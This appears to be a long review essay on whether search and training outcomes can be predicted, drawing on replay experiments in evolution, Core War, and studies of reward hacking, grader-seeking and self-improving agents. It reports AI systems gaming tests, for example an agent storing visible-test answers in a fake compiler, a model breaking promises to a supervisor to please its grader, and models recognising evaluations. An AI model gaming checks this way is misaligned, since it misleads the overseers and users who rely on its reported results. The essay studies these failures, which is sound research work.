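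The method is much less useful for very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, whereas 100 million real conversations would produce about ten.

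## Whether repeated runs end in the same place

Researchers can measure run-to-run variation by repeating a search with a different random seed. Unlike surprise, this variation does not depend on anyone's expectations.

This variation affects how much people can learn from a surprise. If an unforeseen behavior appears in every run, one run is enough to discover it, and the next team can plan for it. If it appears in one run out of 300, a team that runs the search 100 times will probably miss it. The hide-and-seek paper used three seeds, which is too few to distinguish a stage that always occurs from one that usually does.

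Suppose a search can end in several distinct outcomes, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The chance that two independent runs end in the same one is

*R* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

*R* is 1 if one outcome is certain and 0.25 if four are equally likely. *Ploidy and the Predictability of Evolution in Fisher's Geometric Model* (Venkataram, Sellis and Petrov, 2013) uses the inverse, 1/*R*, to count the "effective number" of paths by which a simulated population could have reached its final state. With four equally likely outcomes, this number is 4.

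Whether repeated runs end in the same place depends on what counts as the same outcome. Two runs may each produce a simulated walker that reaches the end of a course, but one walker may hop and the other crawl.

### Gould's tape

In the 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould popularized the question of what would happen if the history of life were rewound to some point in the past and run again. Gould thought evolution would take a radically different course, and doubted that anything like humans would appear even in a million replays. *Evolution* takes the opposite view, based on *convergence*, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. For example, bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, evolved flagellar motors independently.

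*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould described two different experiments. One restarts history from exactly the same conditions, and the other starts with a small difference. Both test for *contingency*, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone differently.

Gould wrote that nobody could rerun the history of life to see whether it would turn out the same way, but a computer program is easy to rerun. Restarting it with the same random seed repeats the run exactly, while a new seed keeps the starting conditions and changes the random events. Even a search that is open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition could turn out the same way every time, because the definition concerns an observer who follows a single run.

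### How a replay experiment works

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to do this for evolutionary algorithms. A replay experiment has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome that is easy to recognize, and a past run in which it occurred.
2. Save the complete state of that run at several points. If nobody saved it at the time, rerunning the program with its original seed will usually recreate it.
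3. Restart the search many times from each saved point, with a new seed each time and all other settings unchanged. In a run of 1,000 generations, a restart from generation 300 gets another 700.
4. Count how many restarts reach the outcome. Their share is the *potentiation* of the population at that point.
5. Look for places where potentiation changes sharply, and examine what happened there.

Ferguson and Lalejini demonstrated the method on a simple task, classifying a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. They evolved 1,000 separate populations of 500 programs each for 200 generations. Only three populations produced a perfect program, while 529 got stuck when their best program passed 75% of the training cases. They then restarted each of the three successful runs 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared, for a total of about 36,700 restarts.

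In one of these runs, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but potentiation, the chance of eventual success, hardly changed. At generation 39, potentiation jumped from 1% to 40%, although the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57, nearly every restart succeeded, 18 generations before the original run found its first perfect program. In another run, the largest jump in potentiation, from 5% to 62%, came with a rise of only one percentage point in the best score. In the last run, the best score climbed past 75%, but a perfect solution became no more likely, and potentiation fell substantially at one stage.

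With 100 restarts per generation, chance cannot plausibly explain a jump from 1% to 40%. Someone who watched only the scores would have missed when the first run's success became likely, and would have focused on an improvement at generation 28 that made little difference. The important event can even look like a setback. Ferguson and Lalejini describe an earlier replay experiment on digital organisms in which a single harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving a simple form of learning by 64 percentage points. The learning appeared 26 steps later in the lineage.

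The method can explain an outcome only after some run has produced it, so it can't be used to predict a behavior that nobody has seen. It also takes far more computation than the original search. Ferguson and Lalejini note that nobody yet knows whether the events that mattered in one population also matter in others.

### The bacteria that came to use citrate

Replay experiments began in microbiology, where researchers can freeze living samples and revive them years later. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has followed twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single ancestor. The researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. The bacteria live on a limited supply of glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present.

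After more than 31,000 generations, or about 15 years, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate and grew several times larger. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, none of the other eleven had evolved this ability after 70,000 generations. Minnich and Hovde (2025) write in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that this was still the case.

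The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. Zachary Blount and others tested this by restarting the population from frozen samples from 16 points in its history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made it more likely.

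According to Blount and colleagues' summary, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that using citrate would have given the original ancestor a slight advantage. But early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave much larger advantages, so bacteria with those mutations would have outcompeted any that could use citrate. After those mutations had spread, using citrate became a disadvantage. Further mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

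One success in twelve populations is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from about 0.2% to 38% per population. That chance also depends on the conditions. Blount and colleagues mention a later study in which researchers obtained more citrate users, but only under prolonged and intense selection for that ability.

Other results of the experiment were much more repeatable. All twelve populations evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher *fitness*, which in biology means success at surviving and reproducing. Beneficial mutations often occurred in the same genes but rarely made the same change to the DNA. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species and similarly found that separate populations were usually most alike in overall fitness, less alike in particular traits, and least alike in their genes. They did not attempt a formal statistical analysis.

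In the survey, populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often differed more in other environments. Repeated runs of an AI system could likewise match on every training score but behave differently in use.

### Self-copying programs

*Replaying the Tape* (1998) was one of the first systematic studies of digital evolution. In it, Taylor and Hallam ran Cosmos, a system of self-copying programs similar to Tierra, 19 times with the same 64 ancestor programs and settings, changing only the random seed. They then compared the runs on twelve measures, including program length, reproduction time and the number of program types.

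Five of the measures, including population size and age at death, were much the same in every run. On the other measures, Taylor and Hallam estimated that each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the other runs. But when they compared how much a measure *changed* from one sample to the next, the differences almost disappeared. They concluded that all the runs behaved in the same general way, and that small differences accumulated into different outcomes.

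In the same way, two counters that each move up or down by one on a coin toss follow the same rule but are typically about 14 apart after 100 tosses each. However, Taylor and Hallam took only ten samples from each run, so they could easily have missed modest differences in the rate of change.

They also proposed a rule of thumb. If a rerun has at least a one-third chance of differing significantly from the original, the chance that *n* reruns all resemble it is at most (2/3)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at eight reruns, so they recommended nine runs in total. The rule is reasonable for finding common variations, but rare outcomes require many more runs. For an outcome with probability *p*, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

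*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*)

| Outcome | Chance per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly different result in Cosmos | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| Citrate use, if the observed share is the true rate | 1 in 12 | 35 |
| A perfect program in Ferguson and Lalejini's task | 3 in 1,000 | 998 |

Where a run ends can depend on its starting population as well as its random seed. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami let digital organisms adapt to one environment and then moved copies of them to another. The organisms adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. This effect was weaker when the new environment was very different from the old one than when the two were similar. A big change in conditions may therefore make populations with different histories more alike.

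In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions in Avida and found that 914 could copy themselves. They put ten copies of each self-copying program into one population, let it evolve, and traced the most common program at the end back to its ancestor among the 914. They did this 200 times.

The three of the 914 programs that were fittest at the start were the ancestors of the winners in 37, 49 and 45 runs, about 65% of the total. No other program won more than five times. At these rates, two runs would have the same winner about 15% of the time, so the effective number of outcomes is between six and seven. If all 914 programs had been equally likely to win, two runs would have had the same winner only about 0.1% of the time.

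The results were different when each program evolved alone. The 914 programs belong to two families with different ways of copying themselves, and no single mutation leads from one to the other. Only one family evolved the ability to perform logical calculations, which Avida rewards with extra running time. If a self-copying program appears rarely and evolves without competitors, the outcome depends heavily on which one it is, but when many compete at the start, the winner is usually one of the same few.

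### Digital Red Queen

Unlike the searches described so far, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a modern AI model. It had a language model evolve programs, called warriors, for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponents' code. A warrior can crash an opponent by placing an instruction in its path that ends any process that executes it, and it can protect itself by running many processes at once.

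At each step of a battle, the warriors still running share a fixed score. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

The search proceeds in rounds. It starts with one warrior, *w*₀, and in round *t* it looks for the warrior that does best in battle against all the earlier champions together:

*w*ₜ = the *w* that maximizes E[score of *w* against *w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁]

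Within a round, the language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) writes new warriors and modifies old ones. The program sorts them by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind, which preserves variety. When Kumar and colleagues removed the sorting, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

The first experiments were single rounds, each aimed at one of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7% of the human ones on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each target, 283 of the 294 were defeated or tied by at least one evolved warrior. A single evolved warrior defeated or tied only about 28% of them on average, so most evolved warriors were specialists.

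Kumar and colleagues then ran multiple rounds starting from each of 96 human warriors. They tested the champions against 317 human warriors. A champion's *generality* was the share of these that it defeated or tied, and its scores against all 317 served as a profile of its behavior. Average generality rose over the rounds, and the profiles from different runs became more alike, which Kumar and colleagues had largely not expected. This similarity is stronger evidence of convergence than agreement between seeds would be, because the runs began with different opponents.

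The warriors' source code did not converge across runs. Kumar and colleagues used another AI model to turn each program into a list of numbers representing its text, and the variation in these lists across runs stayed about the same. The runs were moving toward similar performance with different programs. This resembles the pattern in bacteria and fits the view that people can predict results better than methods.

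The convergence was weak, however. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could see it only by combining many runs. At the rate they measured, full agreement would take an exponentially large number of rounds. The profiles also record results, not tactics. If two warriors each defeat or tie 80% of the same opponents, their successes must overlap on at least 60% of those opponents, even if they fight in completely different ways. All the runs also used the same language model, which might have pushed them in the same direction, although that would probably have made the code more alike too.

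Finally, Kumar and colleagues asked whether anyone could predict a warrior's generality without running it. They fitted a simple linear formula to the numbers that represented the source code, and tested its predictions with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a warrior's actual generality, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average. A value of 0 means that the formula does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it is always right. The result was 0.461, so the typical error was about 27% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

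This is impressive because a small change to a warrior's code can reverse the result of a battle, and measuring generality directly takes 317 simulated matchups of up to 80,000 steps. It is also a small example of learning something about a complex program without running it. But most of the error remains, and the formula might do worse on warriors from another source, since all the warriors tested came from *Digital Red Queen*.

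### When coevolution goes in circles

Coevolving populations may also fail to settle anywhere. Suppose each new player in rock-paper-scissors learns only to beat the latest champion. If the champion plays rock, the next will play paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. Every champion beats its predecessor, but the hundredth is no better than the first. Two runs could follow the same cycle and still end in different places if one was a step ahead when the experimenter stopped them.

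Training against all past champions removes the reason to keep switching strategies. Against three opponents, one playing rock, one paper and one scissors, every choice wins once, loses once and draws once. A more complex game may have a strategy that does fairly well against all past champions, and the search can then find it. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer of these sets when each round used up to ten earlier champions than when it used only the latest one.

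Most games mix cycles with differences in skill. In a simple model, each player has a skill level *s* and also prefers rock, paper or scissors. Player *a* beats player *b* if

(*s*ₐ − *s*_b) + *c* × *r*(*a*, *b*) > 0

where *r* is 1 if *a*'s preference beats *b*'s, −1 if it loses and 0 if they are the same, and *c* is the importance of the preference. If *c* is 1, a rock player who is half a point more skilled than a paper player will still lose, but one who is two points more skilled will win. Coevolution can go in circles among players of similar skill. It makes lasting progress if it can find improvements in skill that are large compared with *c*.

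Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that many real games, including Go and StarCraft II, have a shape of this kind. They pictured the possible strategies as a spinning top, with stronger strategies higher up and the width representing the number of cycles at each height. The top is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. In the simple model, this means *c* matters most at intermediate skill. They concluded that training needs a large and varied enough population of opponents to get past the wide part.

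This suggests that separate runs should agree more as they approach perfect play. But a program can be far stronger than any human and still not be close to perfect play. KataGo is superhuman at Go, but it loses to a program that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained to attack it, and that program loses to human amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the nine rounds of attack and defense by Tseng and colleagues, however, the newest version of each side could generally beat the other side's older versions, so the two sides were not simply repeating a cycle.

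### What makes runs agree

Repeated runs are most likely to match in how well their products perform, and least likely to match in the code or genes behind that performance. Their results also tend to be similar when selection is strong and the best candidates all compete from the start, as the 914 programs in Avida did. In coevolution, training against a long history of opponents makes similar results more likely. Runs are more likely to diverge if an outcome needs several preparatory steps that bring little immediate advantage, as citrate use did. Blount and colleagues add that populations are less likely to converge the longer they have evolved apart.

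It is less clear how far this applies to systems that generate their own environments, such as POET. In Cosmos and Core War, the programs affect one another, but the rules and the physical layout stay the same. In POET, an accident early in a run can also change the courses that later walkers face, so differences between runs might grow faster. The replay experiments that Ferguson and Lalejini review involve microbes, viruses, worms and digital organisms, but not systems of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from replays described by Blount and colleagues, in which a virus's ability to enter *E. coli* by a new route depended on mutations in the bacteria, which were evolving at the same time.

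The three original POET runs are too few to show how often a particular skill appears, but researchers could measure this for the walker that learned to stand up among stumps by replaying its run. They could restart it many times from just before iteration 400, when the course with stumps appeared, and many times from just before iteration 1,175, when the walker was transferred to flat ground. If 90% of the early restarts ended with an upright walker on flat ground, the stumps were probably only one of many ways to get there, but if only 2% did, the original result was lucky. Each restart would need the saved state of every course and every walker, because they all affect what happens next.

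Comparing whole runs would be harder, since each run would produce its own courses. Researchers could test the walkers from each run on the courses from all the others, much as Kumar and colleagues tested their champions against the same 317 human-written warriors.

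## Whether stronger search is harder to predict

Most of these replays held the amount of search fixed, but researchers can make a search stronger by running it for longer, giving it more computing power or starting with a more capable model. There are arguments both ways about whether this makes the outcome harder to predict.

A stronger search tries more strategies, so it is more likely to reach rare ones, including some that nobody has listed. In hide-and-seek, the seekers took about 380 million games to learn box surfing, and with small training batches the agents did not even learn to lock the ramps. But a stronger search also gets closer to the best strategy available, which people can sometimes work out in advance. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, while a game between beginners could end in a draw or a win for either side.

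### Some exploit or a particular exploit

Suppose an exploit exists that scores better than any honest solution, and each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The chance that *n* independent trials find it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

This chance is about 9.5% for 100,000 trials and 99.995% for 10 million. The outcome is hardest to predict at about 693,000 trials, where the chance is 50%. Beyond that point, more trials make it safer to predict that the program will use the exploit.

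Now suppose the one-in-a-million chance is divided equally among 1,000 exploits, so that each trial has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding any particular one.

| Trials | Chance of finding at least one exploit | Chance of finding the highest-scoring exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |
| 10 billion | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

A search of 10 million trials finds about ten exploits on average. A forecaster can be nearly certain that the search will use an exploit but is unlikely to guess which one. A search of 10 billion trials finds practically all the exploits and keeps the best. A forecaster with a complete list of the exploits and their scores could then name the winner. Without that list, the larger search is no easier to predict, and OpenAI's researchers had no such list when their agents discovered box surfing.

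Trials in real searches are not independent, unlike those in the example. In reinforcement learning, a strategy that earns more reward becomes more common, so one lucky discovery may be enough for it to spread. Some strategies also depend on earlier ones. A seeker was very unlikely to discover box surfing before it had learned to climb ramps, so the chance of discovering it in any one game rose sharply during training.

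### Abrupt change and smooth decline

Two papers from 2022 gave different impressions of how behavior changes as optimization gets stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and epidemic response, and separately measured how well the agents achieved the true goal. They also varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size or training length.

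More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse on the true goal, and sometimes the change was abrupt. One traffic task rewarded agents for high average speed, although the true goal was a short commute. Agents with neural networks above a certain size stopped the cars they controlled so that the other cars could go faster. If ten cars travel at 10 meters per second and stopping one lets the rest travel at 15, the average speed rises to 13.5, but one car never arrives. Tests of agents with smaller networks would have given little warning of this behavior.

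Gao, Schulman and Hilton found smooth curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied language models whose answers are scored by a reward model, a network trained to imitate human ratings. A large reward model stood in for the humans, and the researchers trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one method of optimization, a language model wrote *n* answers and the program kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. They measured how far this moved the answers from the original model's usual ones by

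*d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The large model's score for the chosen answers, relative to the starting point, closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The true score rises until *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, although the small model's score keeps rising. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best choice would be about 1,400 answers, and with about 200 billion the true score would be back where it started. Since α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, researchers could estimate the curve for a size they had not tried.

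The results are compatible. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and many small changes can add up to a smooth curve even if some of them are sudden. Pan and colleagues studied agents with a single task, where one new strategy can change the whole result. The smooth curve also forecasts only how much quality the chosen answers will lose, not whether they will become too long, too flattering or bad in some other way.

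### Longer training and the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether, as training proceeds, language models increasingly do what their grader rewards when developers or users want something else. The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. This tendency is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what developers and users want, so a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows its developers.

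The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the prompt had described the grader instead, a model might have disbelieved the description or recognized it as a test.

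We can use the results of about 300 attempts per condition to calculate how well a forecaster would guess whether a copy breaks its promise, assuming the two copies are equally common.

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Best guesses correct, without knowing which documents the copy had | 68% | 52% |
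| Best guesses correct, knowing the documents | 68% | 89% |

Longer training therefore made the model easier to predict for someone who knew what it had learned about its grader, but harder for everyone else. Developers know what they meant the grader to reward, but they can't easily check whether the model has learned something else about it.

The same tendency appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

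These results are strong evidence of a trend within one training run, though the trend varied between evaluations. The early version's figures are also hard to interpret, because both sets of documents made it break far fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that just reading about honesty had this effect. Models can also recognize that they are being evaluated. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style, so the evaluation may understate how much the grader influences it.

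### Which traits spread

Researchers have begun to explain such trends with mathematics from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes under selection. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward *w*, and the answers do not otherwise change, the average level of a trait *s* changes by

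Δ*s̄* = Cov(*w*, *s*) / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average reward and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a certain phrase and earn 0.6 on average, while the others earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so after one round about 23% of answers contain the phrase. If the advantage stays the same, the share passes 90% after 20 rounds.

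The phrase can spread without helping to earn the reward, as long as better answers happen to contain it. In a simple simulated policy, the researchers gave actions a trait positively correlated with their quality, and the trait became more common even though the reward depended only on quality. Traits with a negative correlation became rarer, so in this setting the sign of the correlation was enough to predict whether a trait would become more or less common. The researchers also tested how accurately the equation tracks traits in small language models during training.

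Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organizations, introduces a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits spread. The researchers tested it on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

Varied training may create one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post describing a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Every training environment has a reward, so seeking reward can work in many of them.

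A small calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose each environment has its own trick that works only there, and a general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick. Each round of training in an environment makes the strategies that work there 10% more common relative to those that don't. The model gets 100 rounds in total.

| Environments | Rounds in which only the general strategy gains on a given trick | General strategy compared with that trick |
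|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 times rarer |
| 2 | 50 | About 8.5 times rarer |
| 4 | 75 | About 1.3 times as common |
| 10 | 90 | About 5 times as common |

The more detailed model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before reward-seeking takes over. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. If real training follows such a rule, developers could estimate in advance when reward-seeking will take over. But the toy model assumes that reward-seeking is a single strategy with a known starting frequency, which is hard to measure in a real model.

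All of these forecasts also require someone to name the trait first. Nobody can measure how a trait correlates with reward if it is too rare to appear in a sample, so this method would not reveal the rare exploits in the earlier example until the search had found them.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

Stronger models do not always exploit their tests more. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, without adding requirements. The researchers, who work at the company Weco AI, defined the *reward hacking gap* as

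Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Running the search for longer did not reliably narrow the gaps, and in several settings the largest ones grew. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, but length was only a weak predictor of individual results (*R*² = 0.21).

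People tend to give stronger models larger tasks, so these effects could offset each other. A developer who switches to a better model and also asks for a program ten times as long might see no improvement.

One search for a C compiler, a program that translates C code, shows how both arguments about stronger search can be right. The search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, where its "compiler" looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

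A table of correct answers will predictably pass a fixed set of tests. If only the visible score counts, such a table is close to the best available strategy, so a strong enough search should be expected to find it. But deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*, and agents more often failed because they built each feature separately. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records could not use columns that the code for joining tables had created.

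Zhao and colleagues do not consider this second kind of failure deliberate reward hacking, but it adds to the gap. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps mainly because they are better programmers. The study is only weak evidence that stronger models are less inclined to exploit a test when they see how to.

The researchers also tried adding visible tests that combined several features. This reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but increased it by 25 on the C compiler. People may struggle to predict whether a fix will help on a particular task, even when the problem is familiar.

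### Agents that rewrite themselves

In a later study from the same company, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger search coincided with less reward hacking. The study started with a simple agent that improves other programs, and a second agent repeatedly rewrote the first agent's code. The underlying language model stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the surrounding code, such as how the agent chose which solution to work on next. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

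The researchers then tested three versions of the agent on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. Each version wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, and saw how fast the kernels ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs and measured how much of the speed gain remained. They counted reward hacking on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program for the original agent, 39% for the version accepted at step 47, and 32% for the final version. The rate was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

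The number of cases falls from 21 to 15 and then to 12. Chance could easily explain the drop from 15 to 12. The overall drop is more convincing, but the 38 results are not independent because many of them share a training program.

The agents saw only public scores while they worked, but the system accepted a rewrite only if it improved results on private data. Selection therefore favored agents whose solutions held up outside the tests they could see, even though no part of it measured reward hacking. The final version also reminded its language model, in every request for code, that the solution would be tested on private data. Someone who knew how the selection worked might have predicted the direction of the change, though Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites caused it.

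One rewrite would have been much harder to predict. A scoring program crashed on all its test cases if any one of them failed, and the final agent included a patch for this. The researchers note that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is encouraging, but the repair also kept the agent from losing points, so it does not show what the agent would do if a fault raised its score.

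The improved agents were also more consistent in one test. When the researchers asked the agents to improve a weather-forecasting program, both improved versions made the same kind of changes in all three runs, with nearly identical gains. The original agent and the human-built one each reached a comparable solution in at most one run. This would be expected if stronger search approaches a single best strategy. However, the result comes from only one task, and the process that produced the agents was less consistent. It accepted seven rewrites in its first run, but two and four in two further runs.

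*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical reason for caution about long sequences of improvements. It studies systems that accept an update only if it passes an automatic check. A check with limited testing time and a limited number of proposals can reliably select updates that raise the score it measures. But Moser and colleagues prove that a series of such updates can raise the measured score every time while the true score falls every time.

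For instance, suppose a program should handle 1,000 inputs and the check tests ten of them. Each update could fix one tested input and break two untested ones. After ten updates, the measured score would rise from 0 to 10 out of 10, but the program would handle ten fewer inputs overall. A forecaster who extrapolated from the measured scores would predict each round's score correctly but wrongly conclude that the program was improving.

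### Forecasting rates without naming strategies

Forecasts of overall progress are already fairly good in some settings. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, the most important part of the change in a model's weights follows nearly a straight line. Extrapolating from early checkpoints to the end of training made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Like the curves of Gao and colleagues, this is a forecast of performance, and a model could reach the predicted score by a method nobody intended.

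Predicting what a trained agent will do in a new environment is harder. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, because researchers lack a principled account of how training history determines behavior there. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made studying how training shapes behavior its first priority, ahead of evaluating existing models. It argued that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

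A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that longer training of the kind o3 received will make a model more responsive to its grader, or that a coding agent given a very large task will probably fail hidden tests that its visible score suggests it should pass. Neither forecast identifies the strategy the model will use. Someone would have to read the code to learn whether the agent had written a table of answers or database features that did not work together. But the hidden tests exposed both problems, and their designers did not need to anticipate either one.

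## Whether surprises in toy environments foretell the behavior of frontier AI

The agent that passed its compiler tests with a table of stored answers was a modern language model doing a realistic programming task. Most of the famous surprises come from much simpler settings, such as Sims's simulated blocks and OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena. People still cite them as warnings about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of late 2026, there is enough evidence about frontier models to check how accurate those warnings have been.

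### Why the surprises might carry over, and why they might not

One reason to expect these surprises to carry over to frontier AI is that a process that keeps whatever scores well will tend to keep unwanted behavior that scores well, once it appears. This should apply to a company that rewards a language model for passing tests as much as to a program that evolves walkers. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from Anthropic, which rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Like Sims's speed score, this reward was a misspecified goal.

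Frontier models differ from toy agents in ways that could matter. The hide-and-seek agents started with random movements and learned only from playing the game. A frontier model first learns to predict human text, so even before anyone rewards it for passing tests, it tends to do roughly what a programmer would do. It also receives its tasks in words and can infer much that the user did not spell out. Sims could rule out falling over as a form of walking only by changing the score or the simulation. Frontier models also act on real computers, which have no errors in simulated physics to exploit.

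These differences do not all make frontier models safer. The human text they are trained on includes explanations of how to cheat on tests. A model that understands what a user wants may still do something else. Real computers have misplaced files, editable test programs and network connections, which can be as useful to an agent as a bug in a physics engine.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes a related argument from human evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues use this argument when they point out that evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control. Others cite the rapid rise of humans as a precedent for a "sharp left turn", in which AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behavior does not. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that evolution shaped human behavior only indirectly, through genes that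 set up a brain and some innate rewards, and each brain then learned for itself. Most of what people learned died with them until culture let them pass it on, and Pope thinks this explains the sudden growth in human abilities. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that acts, and what the network has learned carries over from one step to the next, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

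Pope has also argued that people today are new learners who grew up with different experiences, not ancestral humans who moved to a new environment. If so, birth control is poor evidence about what a trained system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

One reply is that AI could have its own equivalent of culture. Pope acknowledges that progress could become a feedback loop if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out their own training data. In a response later that year, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that such feedback could produce much the same kind of sudden change. Agents that rewrite their own code, like those of Srikanth and colleagues, are an early and limited form of this feedback.

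Another reply is that Pope's objection does not apply to most of the toy cases. Sims's program altered the networks that moved the creatures, and the creatures learned nothing during their ten-second tests. GenProg, which repairs faulty software, edited the code it then tested. Both are more like AI training than like human evolution in the respect that Pope considers decisive. Pope's argument therefore weakens the birth control analogy much more than it weakens the claim that searches exploit their scores.

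### Organisms that recognized a test

Charles Ofria, a digital evolution researcher at Michigan State University, wanted to know how self-copying programs cope with a high mutation rate. In his system, programs that performed certain computational tasks could run their code faster, and so copied themselves faster. This interfered with the experiment, because he wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations separately from speed.

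He therefore tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and let the others stay in the population.

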